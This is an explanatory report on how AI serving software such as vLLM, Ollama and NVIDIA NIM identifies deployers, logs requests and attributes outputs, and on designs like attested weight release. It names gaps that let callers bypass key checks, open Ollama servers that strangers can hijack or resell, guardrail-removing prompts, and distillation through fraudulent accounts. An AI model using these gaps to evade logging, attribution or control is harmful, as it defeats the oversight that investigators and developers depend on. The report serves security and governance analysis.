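# Deployer identification, logging and output attribution built into AI model-serving software

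## Serving software, the parties involved, and the three functions

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that needs a program to run it. Serving software loads the weights into the memory of one or more graphics processors (GPUs), accepts requests, runs the model and returns the outputs. Well-known examples are vLLM, an open-source server common in data centres, and Ollama, which many people run on a single computer.

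Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that it may be unclear whom to investigate when an AI system causes an incident, or whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning one. They propose giving each running session an identifier, with information such as the name of the organisation behind it. For people who run models themselves, they only sketch a service that would work with the serving software and issue identifiers on request. The wider question is whether serving software should have built-in ways to identify who is running a model, log how people use it, and trace outputs back to it. Each function needs a hook, a place in the code where the software checks an identity, writes a log entry or marks an output.

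### One request, from application to model and back

Intel's *Inference Request Flow* follows one question through a self-hosted cluster of machines. The question was "What color is the sky? One word." The model answered "Blue.", and at least five programs handled the exchange.

The application sends the question over an encrypted connection, together with a key. An outer gateway decrypts the request and forwards it to LiteLLM, which looks the key up in its database and rejects the request if the key is invalid. Both are gateways, separate programs that stand in front of serving software to check, route and record requests. LiteLLM also applies budgets and rate limits, chooses a back end, and translates the request into the format the back end expects, according to its *Life of a Request*. In Intel's cluster, the request then reaches an inner gateway, where a scheduler picks one of several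 copies of the model based on each copy's queue length, memory use and load.

The request then reaches vLLM. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes three kinds of process that do the remaining work. An API server receives the request and splits the text into tokens, the word fragments the model operates on. An engine core decides which requests run at each step. GPU workers, one per GPU, hold the weights and do the computation. Each pass through the model produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token based on those scores, repeating this process until the answer is complete. vLLM then converts the tokens back into text, and the API server sends it to the caller.

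vLLM already has much of what a hook would need. Its settings can make the API server require a key or a client certificate, log requests and outputs, or return a request ID with each answer. Another setting adds the deployer's own code to the handling of web requests. A deployer can also load a "logits processor", which is code that alters the token scores just before each token is chosen. vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors* has instructions for doing this at start-up without changing vLLM's source code. A logits processor could add a watermark, which is a statistical pattern in the choice of tokens. The server can sign an answer only after the text is finished. A check of which model the server is running would belong with the GPU workers, since they load the weights.

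A hook's position determines what it can miss. vLLM also works as a Python library without a server, and a program that calls the model this way bypasses any key check or log in the API server. A logits processor still runs, because it sits in the engine. A gateway covers even less than the API server, because it handles only the traffic that the deployer routes through it. Yet vLLM's *Security* advises deployers to put vLLM behind a reverse proxy (a kind of gateway) that adds authentication, rate limits and logging. Following this advice moves much of the checking and recording from the serving software to a program that the deployer chooses and configures.

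### Who runs what

The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The deployer runs the model, or a product built on it. The host supplies the computers, and the user is the person or program sending the requests. One company can fill several of these roles. Who can install a hook and who can remove it depends on how the roles are divided.

Often the developer serves its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The weights stay inside the company, which also controls the serving software and the logs, so it is clear who would have to follow a rule about hooks. But many users reach the model through another company's product. Chan and colleagues describe chains of deployers, in which company A offers an API (an interface for other programs) to company B, B builds its own system on top, and user C deals only with B. A's records then show only B's account, unless B passes on more information.

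A cloud company may serve the model instead. Amazon does this through Bedrock and Google through Vertex, and both offer models that other companies trained. The cloud company is then both host and deployer. It runs the serving software, so it can log how the model is used. How much the developer learns about that use depends on its agreement with the cloud company.

Someone who downloads published weights needs no such agreement. This deployer installs vLLM or Ollama on its own or rented machines and answers requests itself. The developer may hear nothing from the deployer after the download. The host, if there is one, has the deployer's account and payment records but normally cannot see the prompts. Every hook is in open-source software that the deployer configures and can rewrite. Built-in identification and logging are difficult mostly because the deployer controls the hooks that are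 supposed to identify it.

A single product can mix all of these. LiteLLM accepts requests in one format and passes them to OpenAI, Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex or over a hundred other back ends. When one back end fails, its router can fall back to a different group of models. Two identical requests sent a minute apart may therefore go to serving software run by different companies, and a record of which application sent them would not show which model answered.

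### Two meanings of "deployer"

The research literature and European law use "deployer" for different parties. Chan and colleagues define a deployer as an organisation that runs AI systems for users. Their examples, from April 2024, are Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere. They count people who run a system for themselves, even on rented hardware, as users without a deployer.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", with an exception for personal, non-professional activity (European Commission, *Article 3*). A company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name is a "provider". Yesiltuna (2026) compares the final wording with an earlier version that called the deployer the "user". The Act's deployer is thus often the party that Chan and colleagues would call the user.

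The table below classifies some common cases under a plain reading of the definitions. The last column uses the meaning of "deployer" that applies in the rest of this report, which is anyone who runs a model, or a product built on one, for others or for themselves.

| Case | Chan and colleagues | EU AI Act | Sense used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI runs ChatGPT for the public | Deployer | Provider | Deployer |
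| A start-up sells a product built on another company's API | Deployer in a chain | Downstream provider | Deployer |
| A bank's staff use a chatbot that an outside vendor runs | User | Deployer | User |
| A firm runs downloaded weights for its own staff | Unclear: a deployer serving staff, or a user serving itself | Deployer, possibly also provider | Deployer |
| A hobbyist runs downloaded weights at home for private use | User without a deployer | Outside the definition of deployer | Deployer |

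Of the three definitions, only the wide one includes the hobbyist. Hobbyists run the same serving software at home as companies do, so a function built into that software would reach them too. Legal duties, however, depend on the Act's definition, and the bank in the table may have some without operating any serving software.

### Three questions that need separate answers

Identification is meant to show who is running the model, logging to record what people ask it to do, and attribution to show whether a particular output came from it.

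Deployer identification lets outsiders find out who is running a model. Those outsiders might include an investigator, or a shop whose website an AI agent is flooding with orders. API keys serve a different purpose. They let the deployer recognise its own customers, but they don't tell outsiders who the deployer is.

Intel's log entries for the question about the sky show how much the answers can differ. The inner gateway's access log records the caller as 10.233.104.75, LiteLLM's internal address, so the entry shows one program calling another but doesn't identify a person or company. A second record, in the tracing tool Langfuse, contains the question, the answer and the time the exchange took (0.646 seconds). If the word "Blue." later turned up in a stranger's e-mail, neither record would connect that e-mail to this cluster, since any other model or person could have written the word.

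Even the cluster's own records can be inconsistent. LiteLLM stores each answer for ten minutes, and if the same question comes in again during that time, it returns the stored copy in about 0.06 seconds instead of two. vLLM never receives the repeated request, so a log inside vLLM would have one entry for an answer that the deployer delivered twice. Signing each answer would help with the e-mail if the signature stayed attached to the text, but it would not show which question produced the answer.

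### Mandatory, default-on and optional

A function is mandatory if a rule requires it, default-on if it runs unless the deployer switches it off, and optional if it stays off until the deployer switches it on.

vLLM has functions of both of the latter sorts. Its request log is optional. Its "system fingerprint" is default-on: unless the deployer chooses otherwise, vLLM attaches to its responses a short string with the software's version number and part of a hash of the configuration. The deployer can leave the string out with one setting. Despite the name, it does not identify anybody, and two strangers who run the same version with the same model and settings could well return the same string. One of the available modes lets the deployer substitute any text it likes. An honest deployer could put its name there, and a dishonest one could put somebody else's, because vLLM inserts the text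 as given.

A function is mandatory if a rule requires it, whatever the software's default setting. For example, a law could require certain companies to keep logs even though their serving software leaves logging off until they turn it on. Someone with the source code can delete a mandatory function as easily as an optional one, though the consequences differ if a regulator finds out.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and attestation

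A hash is a fixed-length value that a program computes from data of any length. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second piece of data with the same hash or recover the data from its hash, although anyone can guess a short text like "Blue." and test the guess. To check keys, a vLLM server stores a hash of each key it accepts, computed with the standard function SHA-256, and a request must include a key that matches one of these hashes. The check shows only that the sender has an accepted key, so someone with a stolen key also passes.

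The signer computes a digital signature from a message with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the message has not changed and that the holder of the private key signed it. Chan and colleagues suggest signatures as a defence against an attacker who makes up an identifier and claims that someone else issued it. But a public key does not by itself identify its owner, so the attacker can quickly generate a pair of keys and attach any name to it.

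A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular company, person or web address. The signer is a certificate authority, an organisation that others already trust. Browsers depend on certificates for every secure website, and Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, issues them automatically. How well a certificate establishes identity depends on what the authority checked before signing. Proof that somebody controls a web address is much weaker than proof of who they are.

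Attestation provides evidence of which software a machine has loaded. A processor or security chip computes hashes of the software and signs them with a private key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A remote party verifies the signature using the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. If a deployer had deleted the logging code, the hashes would not match. The evidence doesn't include the deployer's name unless someone adds it by other means, and an owner who never has to produce the evidence can run any version of the software.

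## What self-hosted serving software does by default

Most of vLLM's features for identification, logging and attribution are off until the deployer turns them on. If the deployer starts vLLM with only a model's name, the server answers anyone who can reach it. It prints a line for every web request but leaves out the prompt and the answer. It also sends vLLM's maintainers a short report on the hardware and settings, without the deployer's name.

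### The main packages compared

Other packages differ in the details. SGLang, like vLLM, is an open-source server for data centres, while llama.cpp runs compressed models on ordinary computers. TensorRT-LLM, from the chip maker NVIDIA, is an engine tuned for the company's own GPUs. NVIDIA's NIM is a container (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) that includes an engine and fetches a model for it. A dash in the table marks an unconfirmed default.

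| Package | Key required | Requests logged | Usage reports to maintainers | Marks on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | No, optional | Web requests, without prompts or outputs | On | Version string beside the text, nothing in it |
| Ollama | No | — | None known | None known |
| SGLang | No, optional | Off | None known | None known |
| llama.cpp | No, optional | — | None known | None known |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | — | — | On | None known |
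| NVIDIA NIM | No, and no option for one | — | Off in at least one NIM | None known |

Most of the vLLM row comes from Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*, the manual for a commercial package built on vLLM. The manual lists the logits-processor setting, the obvious place to add a watermark, as empty by default, and the setting that returns a request ID with each answer as off by default. The version string is the "system fingerprint" described earlier.

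SGLang's *Server Arguments* gives the default network address as 127.0.0.1, which other machines can't connect to. A separate listing, *server arguments*, shows that logging of requests and responses is off by default. But the sample configuration file near the top of SGLang's own page opens the server to the network, turns on request logging, and doesn't set a key. People copy sample files, so the settings in use may differ greatly from the official defaults. Even when a program sends a key, it may be only a placeholder, such as the word "EMPTY" in an example from SGLang's *Backend*, an older page.

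NIM has no built-in key check. In its FAQ, NVIDIA refers deployers who want one to a service mesh, which is software that controls which programs in a cluster can connect to each other. NVIDIA's installation package works with a service mesh but doesn't include one.

NVIDIA does require a key at an earlier stage, when a deployer downloads the locked containers. The key is tied to an account, so NVIDIA can know which account downloaded a NIM, though not necessarily who runs it, on how many machines or for whom. vLLM has a similar setting for a token that it presents when it downloads files from Hugging Face, the main public library of models. These download keys are about as close as the packages come to identifying a deployer, and they are used before the server answers any requests.

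### vLLM's key covers only part of the server

Once a deployer sets a key, vLLM checks it only on routes (the web addresses at which a server accepts particular kinds of request) that begin with /v1, /v2 or /inference. According to vLLM's security page, other routes stay open, and some of them run the model just as the protected ones do. Other open routes control the server, and include a way to replace the model's weights while it is running. A deployer who records which key sent each request could therefore still miss every request sent without a key.

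The maintainers' page lists one text-generating route as protected by the key, then later gives it as an example of a way to bypass the key. The second mention is probably a mistake, because the route's prefix is one that the key protects.

Besides the web server, vLLM has an optional second interface on a separate port, with no authentication or encryption. The maintainers intend it only for programs inside a trusted network. Deployers can also load plugins that add routes. A plugin's route outside the three prefixes has no key check unless the plugin adds one, and a plugin can silently replace one of vLLM's core routes because vLLM doesn't yet check for conflicts. Both the second interface and these plugins are off by default.

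Traffic between machines in a cluster is unprotected even in a standard installation. PyTorch, the library that carries much of this traffic, accepts connections from anywhere and sends messages unencrypted. Its developers left out authorisation to make it faster, and they expect the deployer to isolate the network.

This is why vLLM's maintainers strongly recommend a reverse proxy that passes only the routes the deployer has chosen to offer and blocks everything else. The key protects only a list of prefixes and leaves other routes open. When a developer adds a new route to vLLM under some other prefix, the key doesn't cover it, whereas the proxy blocks it until somebody allows it. A built-in identity check or audit log would also need to cover new routes by default, because one attached only to the prefixes that the key protects today would miss requests to any other route.

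### Request logs

vLLM used to log requests unless the deployer told it not to. In *No Received request after vllm v0.10.2*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a user asked why the "Received request" lines had disappeared after an upgrade. The first answer, which reads like the work of a bot, suggested that the server was stuck or short of memory. A later reply gave a simpler reason, which was that vLLM now leaves request logging off by default. Red Hat's manual agrees, and it lists the old switch for turning the log off as deprecated.

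Any deployer who had been using those lines as an audit log lost them in a routine update, without deciding to stop keeping records, and would have found out only by noticing that they were gone. There is still a decent case for the new default, since prompts can contain medical details and company secrets, and keeping a log that nobody reads adds to what a thief could steal. But the change shows that maintainers, by choosing a default, can determine whether a large number of deployers have records.

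vLLM restricted the log further in version 0.11.2, according to the forum's answering bot in *Vllm 0.16.0 version log changes*, which cites a change to the code. Since then, vLLM has written the text of prompts only at debug level, a very detailed setting meant for finding faults, even when the deployer has turned on request logging. The user the bot was answering had turned on request and output logging and tried to set the debug level, but still saw the outputs without the prompts. The bot's advice didn't solve this. The cause may simply be a misspelt setting, since the user and the bot both wrote VLLM_LOG_LEVEL, while the variable in the older thread is VLLM_LOGGING_LEVEL.

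If the bot is right, a deployer who wants a full record of an exchange has to turn on the request log, turn on the output log (which works only if the request log is on), and run the server at debug level to get the prompt. Few deployers will do all three by accident. Hosted services, by contrast, often keep prompts for a time by default.

With none of those settings enabled, a vLLM deployer still has the web server's access log, which shows which network address called which route. If requests pass through a gateway, the logged address is the gateway's, as it was in Intel's cluster.

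### Usage reports that leave out the deployer

vLLM's maintainers have turned off the deployer's own log by default, but they still receive usage reports showing which hardware and configurations people use. An example in vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* lists the cloud provider (Google), the type of processor, the number and type of GPUs (two NVIDIA L4s), the vLLM version, a timestamp and ten or so settings. It gives the model's architecture, which many models can share, but not its name. It starts with a long identifier made of letters and digits, but includes no account, company or email address. Deployers can read the collected data in a file on their own machine, and can stop the reports by setting an environment variable or putting an empty file in the right folder.

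Hugging Face's server, Text Generation Inference, does much the same. According to Hugging Face's *Collection of Usage Statistics*, it sends usage data only when it runs inside a Docker container. It does so when it starts, every 15 minutes while it runs, and when it stops. The example message includes the GPU's temperature but nothing about who owns the GPU.

Early in 2026 the TensorRT-LLM team asked its users about collecting usage data too. A request for comments by arysef, *User Telemetry in TensorRT LLM* (issue 11659 on GitHub), proposed anonymous reports similar to vLLM's, with several ways to opt out. The software would gather data for about ten minutes at a time before sending it. The team had discussed including the uptime, the number and type of GPUs, and the model's architecture "if it's a known one", which would keep a company's private architecture out of the reports.

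NVIDIA now states in the project's README that TensorRT-LLM collects anonymous data by default. NVIDIA's *Telemetry* lists all the configuration settings that the reports may contain, with 234 entries for the PyTorch version alone. The software may report numbers, yes-or-no settings and choices from a fixed list, but it never reports free text, such as a file path, unless NVIDIA has approved the possible values beforehand. This is a sensible precaution, because a file path can easily include the name of a company or a client. Some approved values still reveal which family of model is in use. For example, the setting for the program that separates a model's reasoning from its answer can take values such as qwen3, gemma4 or kimi_k2.

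NVIDIA's telemetry defaults vary by product. For at least one NIM, which appears to serve a biology model, NVIDIA leaves telemetry off until the deployer turns it on.

Three well-known serving packages already send reports to an outside party by default. One more field in those reports could carry the deployer's name, but the reports depend on the deployer's cooperation. Setting a single environment variable, DO_NOT_TRACK, turns off reporting in vLLM and, according to NVIDIA's list of settings, in TensorRT-LLM. Another setting on that list changes the address to which TensorRT-LLM sends its reports, so a deployer could direct them to its own machine.

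The anonymity also has limits. Any server that receives a report also receives the network address it came from, whether or not the maintainers store that address. A cloud provider that saw the vLLM example could search for customers who had started that kind of machine at about that time, and might find only a few.

Some deployers won't accept even anonymous reports. Modular makes a serving product called MAX. On its forum, luigibytes asked in *Telemetry Collection in Enterprise Deployments* how to turn off all telemetry, because the security team at a healthcare company would probably refuse any. Modular replied that it would like to talk and "work something out". One forum post is weak evidence about deployers in general, but a security team that rejects a report on GPU types is unlikely to accept one that names the company unless a law requires it.

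### Ollama servers open to the internet

There is no register of deployers, so outsiders who want to estimate how many people run their own models have to search for servers that respond. SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, did this with Censys, a company that scans the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that they found 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days.

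None of these servers should have been visible under Ollama's defaults, because Ollama, like SGLang, accepts connections only from the machine it runs on until somebody changes a setting. The deployer may have changed it or installed a version in which someone else already had. Either way, Ollama still does not require a key once it accepts outside connections, so the local-only setting is the only default protection.

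Most of the 175,108 servers appeared in the scans only briefly. The scans detected 36% of them exactly once, and these account for under 1% of the 7.23 million observations. A persistent core of about 23,000 servers (13%) accounts for nearly 76% of the observations, with each server detected more than 100 times and around 240 times on average. A smaller group of 5,000 combined high capability with an average uptime of 87%. It seems fair to treat the core as lasting deployments and the rest as experiments, home computers that their owners switch off, and machines whose network address changed between scans.

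Just over 48% of these servers offered tool calling, which lets a model run code or use other software, so their output may be an action on somebody else's system rather than just text. SentinelLABS also found 201 servers with a standard set of instructions that removes the model's safety guardrails. The true number may be higher, because the researchers could count only publicly visible instructions.

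SentinelLABS sorted the servers by the kind of network they were on, such as a large cloud or a home internet provider. It could not classify 16% of servers under one scheme and 19% under another, and it concluded that nearly one-fifth of this infrastructure is anonymous.

That figure is a poor measure of anonymity. A server on an unclassified network still has an address that some organisation assigned, so an investigator has somewhere to start. Classifying the network, for example as a large cloud or a home connection in Ohio, only tells an investigator which company to ask, and that company may release its customer records only to a court. A scan alone therefore probably reveals the names of almost no deployers. It would be more useful to know how many use a host or internet provider that can and will identify them, but the study did not measure this. The study does note that a cloud provider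 can shut down a customer's machine, while there is often no equivalent way to stop a server in somebody's home.

*EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026) reports the same problem with servers in the European Union. Someone looking at a rented machine in a German data centre can see which models it has, but not whether its operator is a student or a company that processes customer data under strict legal duties. Those duties depend on who the operator is and what the service does, neither of which is visible.

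### Why the counts disagree

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from about a thousand to about 300,000. In September 2025, Cisco's security research group, Talos, found just over 1,100 using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of LLM servers left exposed online* reported. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* repeated the search in April 2026 and found over 25,000, about 7,600 of them in the EU. In May 2026, the security company Cyera put the number at roughly 300,000, according to *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026). ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* gives the same figure but took it from a news report, so the two are not independent.

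Shodan's count of exposed Ollama servers rose 22-fold in seven months, but the SentinelLABS data suggest that most of the rise came from Shodan getting better at recognising Ollama. According to the April report, Shodan did improve, but this probably does not explain the whole rise. The SentinelLABS scans ran through much of 2025, including September, and found a persistent core of about 23,000 servers. If Shodan listed only 1,139 that month, it missed the great majority. Its April figure of 25,000 is close to the size of the core, roughly as expected from a single search that catches machines that are nearly always on.

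The 175,108 figure is larger because it counts every server that the scans saw at any time in 293 days, even those that were gone a week later. If the researchers told servers apart by network address, a home computer whose address keeps changing would also count several times. Cyera's number is an estimate, and neither NewMaxx nor ThaiCERT explains how Cyera reached it. It could reflect real growth, a wider search or a looser definition of exposure. The best-supported figure for servers open at any one moment is a few tens of thousands, and it is still unclear whether that number is rising quickly.

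*EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports that, of 254 exposed servers queried in nine EU countries, 8 to 12% had a model loaded at any given time. The rest were idle, but anyone could have made them load one.

### When strangers use or resell the server

Through Ollama's interface, a visitor to an open server can not only query models but also delete one, install another, or create one with new standing instructions, all without a key. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports a test on the author's own server that confirmed deletion works. Tenable, a security company, gives unauthenticated access to Ollama the highest possible severity score, 10 out of 10, while the Ollama project documents the same functions as ordinary features. The owner of an open server may therefore not know which model is answering or who is sending the requests.

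Cyera's figure came with the announcement of a flaw in Ollama. Until version 0.17.1 fixed it, a stranger could read parts of an Ollama server's memory, including other users' conversations and any API keys stored there. If a thief uses one of those keys on another service, that service's records show the key's owner as the user.

According to SentinelLABS, an attacker can use an open server to produce spam or phishing messages in bulk while the owner pays for the electricity. Large providers have fraud teams watching for this, but an open server has none. Many of the servers sit on home connections, and websites tend to trust traffic from these as human. If such a server can also call tools, the attacker's traffic seems to come from an ordinary household.

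A reseller could also put a gateway such as LiteLLM in front of open servers, issue keys to its own customers and charge for access. Nothing in the gateway's design requires the servers' owners to agree. This would resemble the chains of deployers that Chan and colleagues describe, except that the first company in the chain, the server's owner, would not know it was in one. Customers would see only the reseller, and the owner's access log would show only the reseller's gateway. Scans like those of SentinelLABS show which servers are reachable but not who is using them, so they can't be used to measure how common such resale is.

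Resale and hijacking both complicate the case for building deployer identification into serving software. If Ollama attached a verified name to every output, a phishing message written on a hijacked server would carry the name of the server's operator. With no caller check or request log, the operator could show an investigator little more than that the port was open.

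## Authenticating the deployer

Identifying the operator of a server takes three steps, and serving software can carry out only the last. The first is identity proofing, which means establishing who a person or company is, usually from documents. An organisation that accepts the proof then issues a credential, such as a key or a certificate, for a program to present. Finally, another program checks the credential, either at each request or once, when the model starts. vLLM could do this check, as it already does with its optional key for callers, but a built-in function for identifying deployers would still need an outside body to do the proofing and issuing. Many people who run downloaded weights never deal with such a body.

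Companies that sell API access to their models deal with their customers directly and have had to work out all three steps.

### How developers check their customers

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes two checks. For business verification, a company gives its legal name, address, official business documents and, if OpenAI asks, a tax or registration number. The applicant may also have to show that they are authorised to act for the company. OpenAI may compare these details with official records and screen the company for compliance or risk. For identity verification, an individual photographs an original passport, driving licence or similar identity document and may have to add a selfie. OpenAI rejects photocopies, scans and digital ID cards, and each person can verify only one account or organisation.

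OpenAI does not require every API customer to verify their identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) describes the process at its launch as a way to unlock advanced models, and OpenAI still requires it only for certain products, features and models. A customer who fails keeps their existing access, so some API customers have never passed verification.

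Passing the check shows that a real person with a genuine document, or a registered company, was behind the account that day, but not who will use it next month. The check also does little to stop front companies, which can have a valid registration number and a director willing to submit a selfie. OpenAI's list of things to prepare does not mention the company's owners, though its risk screening may cover them. The limit of one organisation per person is useful because anyone who wants a thousand verified organisations has to find a thousand people.

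Companies that rent out computers could run similar checks on deployers who bring their own weights.

### API keys

After any identity proofing, the developer usually issues an API key, a long random string that the customer's program sends with every request. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, call it a static credential and a primary target for state-sponsored thieves, because one key can give lasting and often broad access.

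A valid key identifies one account, but, as with vLLM's key, the server also accepts a stolen copy. The original key keeps working after it is copied, so the owner may not notice the theft until the bill arrives. A reseller can also open its own account and send its customers' requests through it, and the developer will see only a single busy customer.

### Client certificates and workload identities

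A program with a client certificate proves that it holds the matching private key by signing data during the connection, without sending the key itself. A thief who finds an API key in a log file can use it immediately, but a recorded certificate exchange is useless without the private key, so the thief has to get into the machine that holds it.

Large deployers run thousands of programs that start and stop all day, so installing certificates in each one by hand is impractical. Workload identity systems do it automatically. Kurtz and Krawiecka recommend SPIFFE, an open standard that gives cryptographic identities to workloads (running programs) rather than to people. They also want each program to receive access for one task and lose it when the task ends. A thief can do much less with a credential that expires within the hour than with a key that works until someone cancels it.

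The deployer makes up the names, which weakens the authentication. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes the usual arrangement in a cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. A program presents its Kubernetes identity to a secrets broker. The broker trusts Kubernetes and releases whatever its policy allows that identity, but whoever administers the cluster can create identities at will.

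This works well inside one company, where the administrator wants to tell the payroll program from the marketing program. An outsider learns only that a request came from somewhere in that company's cluster, and must already know whose cluster it is. A deployer that has deleted the logging code from its serving software can usually keep using the same certificate, because the certificate identifies the program but does not verify its code.

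### Releasing the weights only to approved software

A developer can close that last gap by keeping the weights locked until the deployer's machine proves which serving software it has loaded. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains the commercial reason for doing this. The model's owner fears that the administrators of somebody else's machines will copy the weights, and customers don't want to send their data to the model's owner.

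The Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed standard from the security company OPAQUE, describes how such a release could work. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE gives an example in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. An enterprise wants to run an AI agent on its own machines to answer questions about its confidential records, and the model's developer wants the weights to run only in serving software it has approved.

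The developer encrypts the weights and prepares a manifest, a file that identifies the weights and sets the rules for releasing the decryption key. The rules list the hashes of approved serving software, called "measurements", and the hardware evidence that a machine must supply. The developer and the custodian, which runs the key service, both sign the manifest. The encrypted weights can then be sent to the customer like any other file.

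The customer starts the serving software inside a trusted execution environment, which the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from the customer's own administrators. The software requests the key, and the key service returns a single-use random challenge. The processor then signs evidence that covers the challenge, the software's measurement and the software's temporary public key. If the manifest requires a GPU, the GPU also supplies evidence.

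The key service now compares the evidence with the policy. It checks that the signatures trace back to the chip makers, that nobody has revoked the certificates, that the evidence was produced for this challenge rather than an earlier one, and that the manifest lists the measurement. In a similar design, NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the verifier also rejects machines with unexpected firmware or disabled security features. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the key to the weights so that only the software holding the temporary private key can decrypt it. An impostor who passed on another machine's evidence couldn't decrypt the key. The serving software then decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

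If the customer later deletes the logging code and restarts the server, the measurement changes and the key service does not release the key. Siddique ran a small software demonstration of this decision, in which the service released the key for the approved measurement and rejected a different one with the reason "measurement not in accepted_measurements". An honest customer who installs a security patch would also be rejected until the new version was on the approved list, so the developer would have to keep up with every update to the serving software.

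A released key can also lapse. The serving software must renew its authorisation at a set interval or stop serving and wipe the key. Siddique warns that a line of Python marking the key as wiped doesn't prove that the key is gone from the machine's memory.

### How mature attested release is

The proposal is at an early stage. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the release as a developer preview with 91 public tests, all of which pass. The tests use made-up hardware evidence and skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs, so they confirm the program's logic but not that it works on a real chip. Siddique's demonstration also used made-up evidence and a placeholder key, and it loaded no weights. OPAQUE says it has run the full exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. This is a vendor's account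 of its own product, but NVIDIA has published much the same sequence of steps, so the mechanism seems sound enough.

Releasing the key only after attestation gives the best evidence of which software is running, but it doesn't identify the deployer. In NVIDIA's flow, the key service confirms the requester's identity separately, so it relies on ordinary credentials, with their problems. A front company that signed the contract and runs the approved software will receive the key.

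The key service can also approve unsafe software. If the serving program has a function that exports the weights, the measurement covers that function too, and the key service will accept it. An attacker who has physically extracted a chip's signing keys can produce valid signatures on false evidence. Help Net Security notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on these chips, and that OPAQUE does not claim to have solved the problem.

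Even so, attested release is the only one of these designs that lets a developer require built-in caller checks and logging. The developer can approve only versions of the serving software that have both, and withhold the decryption key from the rest. This works only while the weights stay secret. Once a developer has published them unencrypted, as the developers of most models on Hugging Face have, anyone can load them without a key.

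### What remains after authentication and attestation succeed

A customer that is who it claims to be and runs the approved software can still take more out of the model than it should. Das (2026) addresses this case in *Beyond Attestation*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft focuses on information richer than an ordinary answer, such as the model's full set of token probabilities or its internal activations, which makes a model easier to copy.

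Das proposes that the machine hold such information back until a gate at the exit has checked that the rules allow this release to this recipient. Where the total number of releases matters, the gate also counts them. The count has to withstand tampering. For example, a customer that has used all 100 of its permitted releases must not be able to reset the count to 20 by restoring an old copy of the virtual machine. The gate also has to cover every way out, including debugging tools and the links between GPUs, because a counter on the API alone would miss releases by other routes.

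Das's informational draft is much less mature than the Weight Custody Manifest. It has a single author, expires on 10 March 2027, and defines no protocol that anyone could install. It does not cover ordinary answers, and Das accepts that a customer entitled to them can still train another model on them.

### Passing on an identifier for each end user

In a chain of deployers, the developer can authenticate only its direct customer. As a partial remedy, OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that deployers add a "safety identifier" to each request, a string that stays the same for each end user. OpenAI's *Safety checks* advises deployers to hash the user's e-mail address or internal ID, so that OpenAI receives a pseudonym. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests a session ID.

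Sending safety identifiers can help deployers keep their own access to a model. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If a deployer's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If they continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the deployer's access to the model. With safety identifiers, OpenAI can instead block the one user responsible. It cannot currently unblock an identifier, even if the block was a mistake, and it relies on the deployer to stop a blocked user from opening another account.

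Some gateways forward the identifier to model providers. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, Vercel's gateway sends one value to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta in whichever field that company uses. It also sends the value when a cloud company such as Amazon serves an OpenAI or Anthropic model, and when a request falls back to another provider. OpenRouter, another gateway, includes the deployer's value in its own hash for providers that require a user identity. If a deployer sends no value, all its users share one identity, and a block that one user triggers can affect the whole account.

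The developer cannot verify the user identifiers a deployer sends. They let the developer group requests by user if the deployer is honest, but a dishonest deployer can spread one heavy user's requests over a thousand invented identifiers. When requests pass through another company, a single identifier might represent all of that company's traffic.

The pseudonyms also offer limited protection, because anyone with a list of e-mail addresses can hash them and check for matches, and two deployers that use the same hash function will give the same person the same identifier. A deployer can prevent both by adding a secret value to the data before hashing it. To learn a person's name, an investigator still has to ask the deployer, which must have kept a record of which identifier belongs to whom.

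The table compares the four designs on the problems that matter most.

| Design | What a successful check proves | Stolen credentials | Resellers and chains | Front companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | The sender has a key for this account | A stolen key works until someone cancels it | The developer sees only the account holder | Pass if they passed the identity check |
| Client certificate or workload identity | The program holds the private key for this name | Harder to steal, and may expire soon | The other side sees only the program that connects | Pass if they passed the identity check |
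| Attested weight release | Approved software is running on genuine hardware | Signing keys taken from a chip allow false evidence | The server can answer a reseller's customers unless its software prevents it | Pass if they run the approved software |
| End-user identifier | Nothing by itself; the deployer claims that the requests come from one user | A thief with the deployer's key can invent users | Works only if every company passes it on honestly | Can invent users |

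### Model copying through fraudulent accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic published figures that show how these checks hold up against a determined customer. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers commonly and legitimately distill their own models. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million of them.

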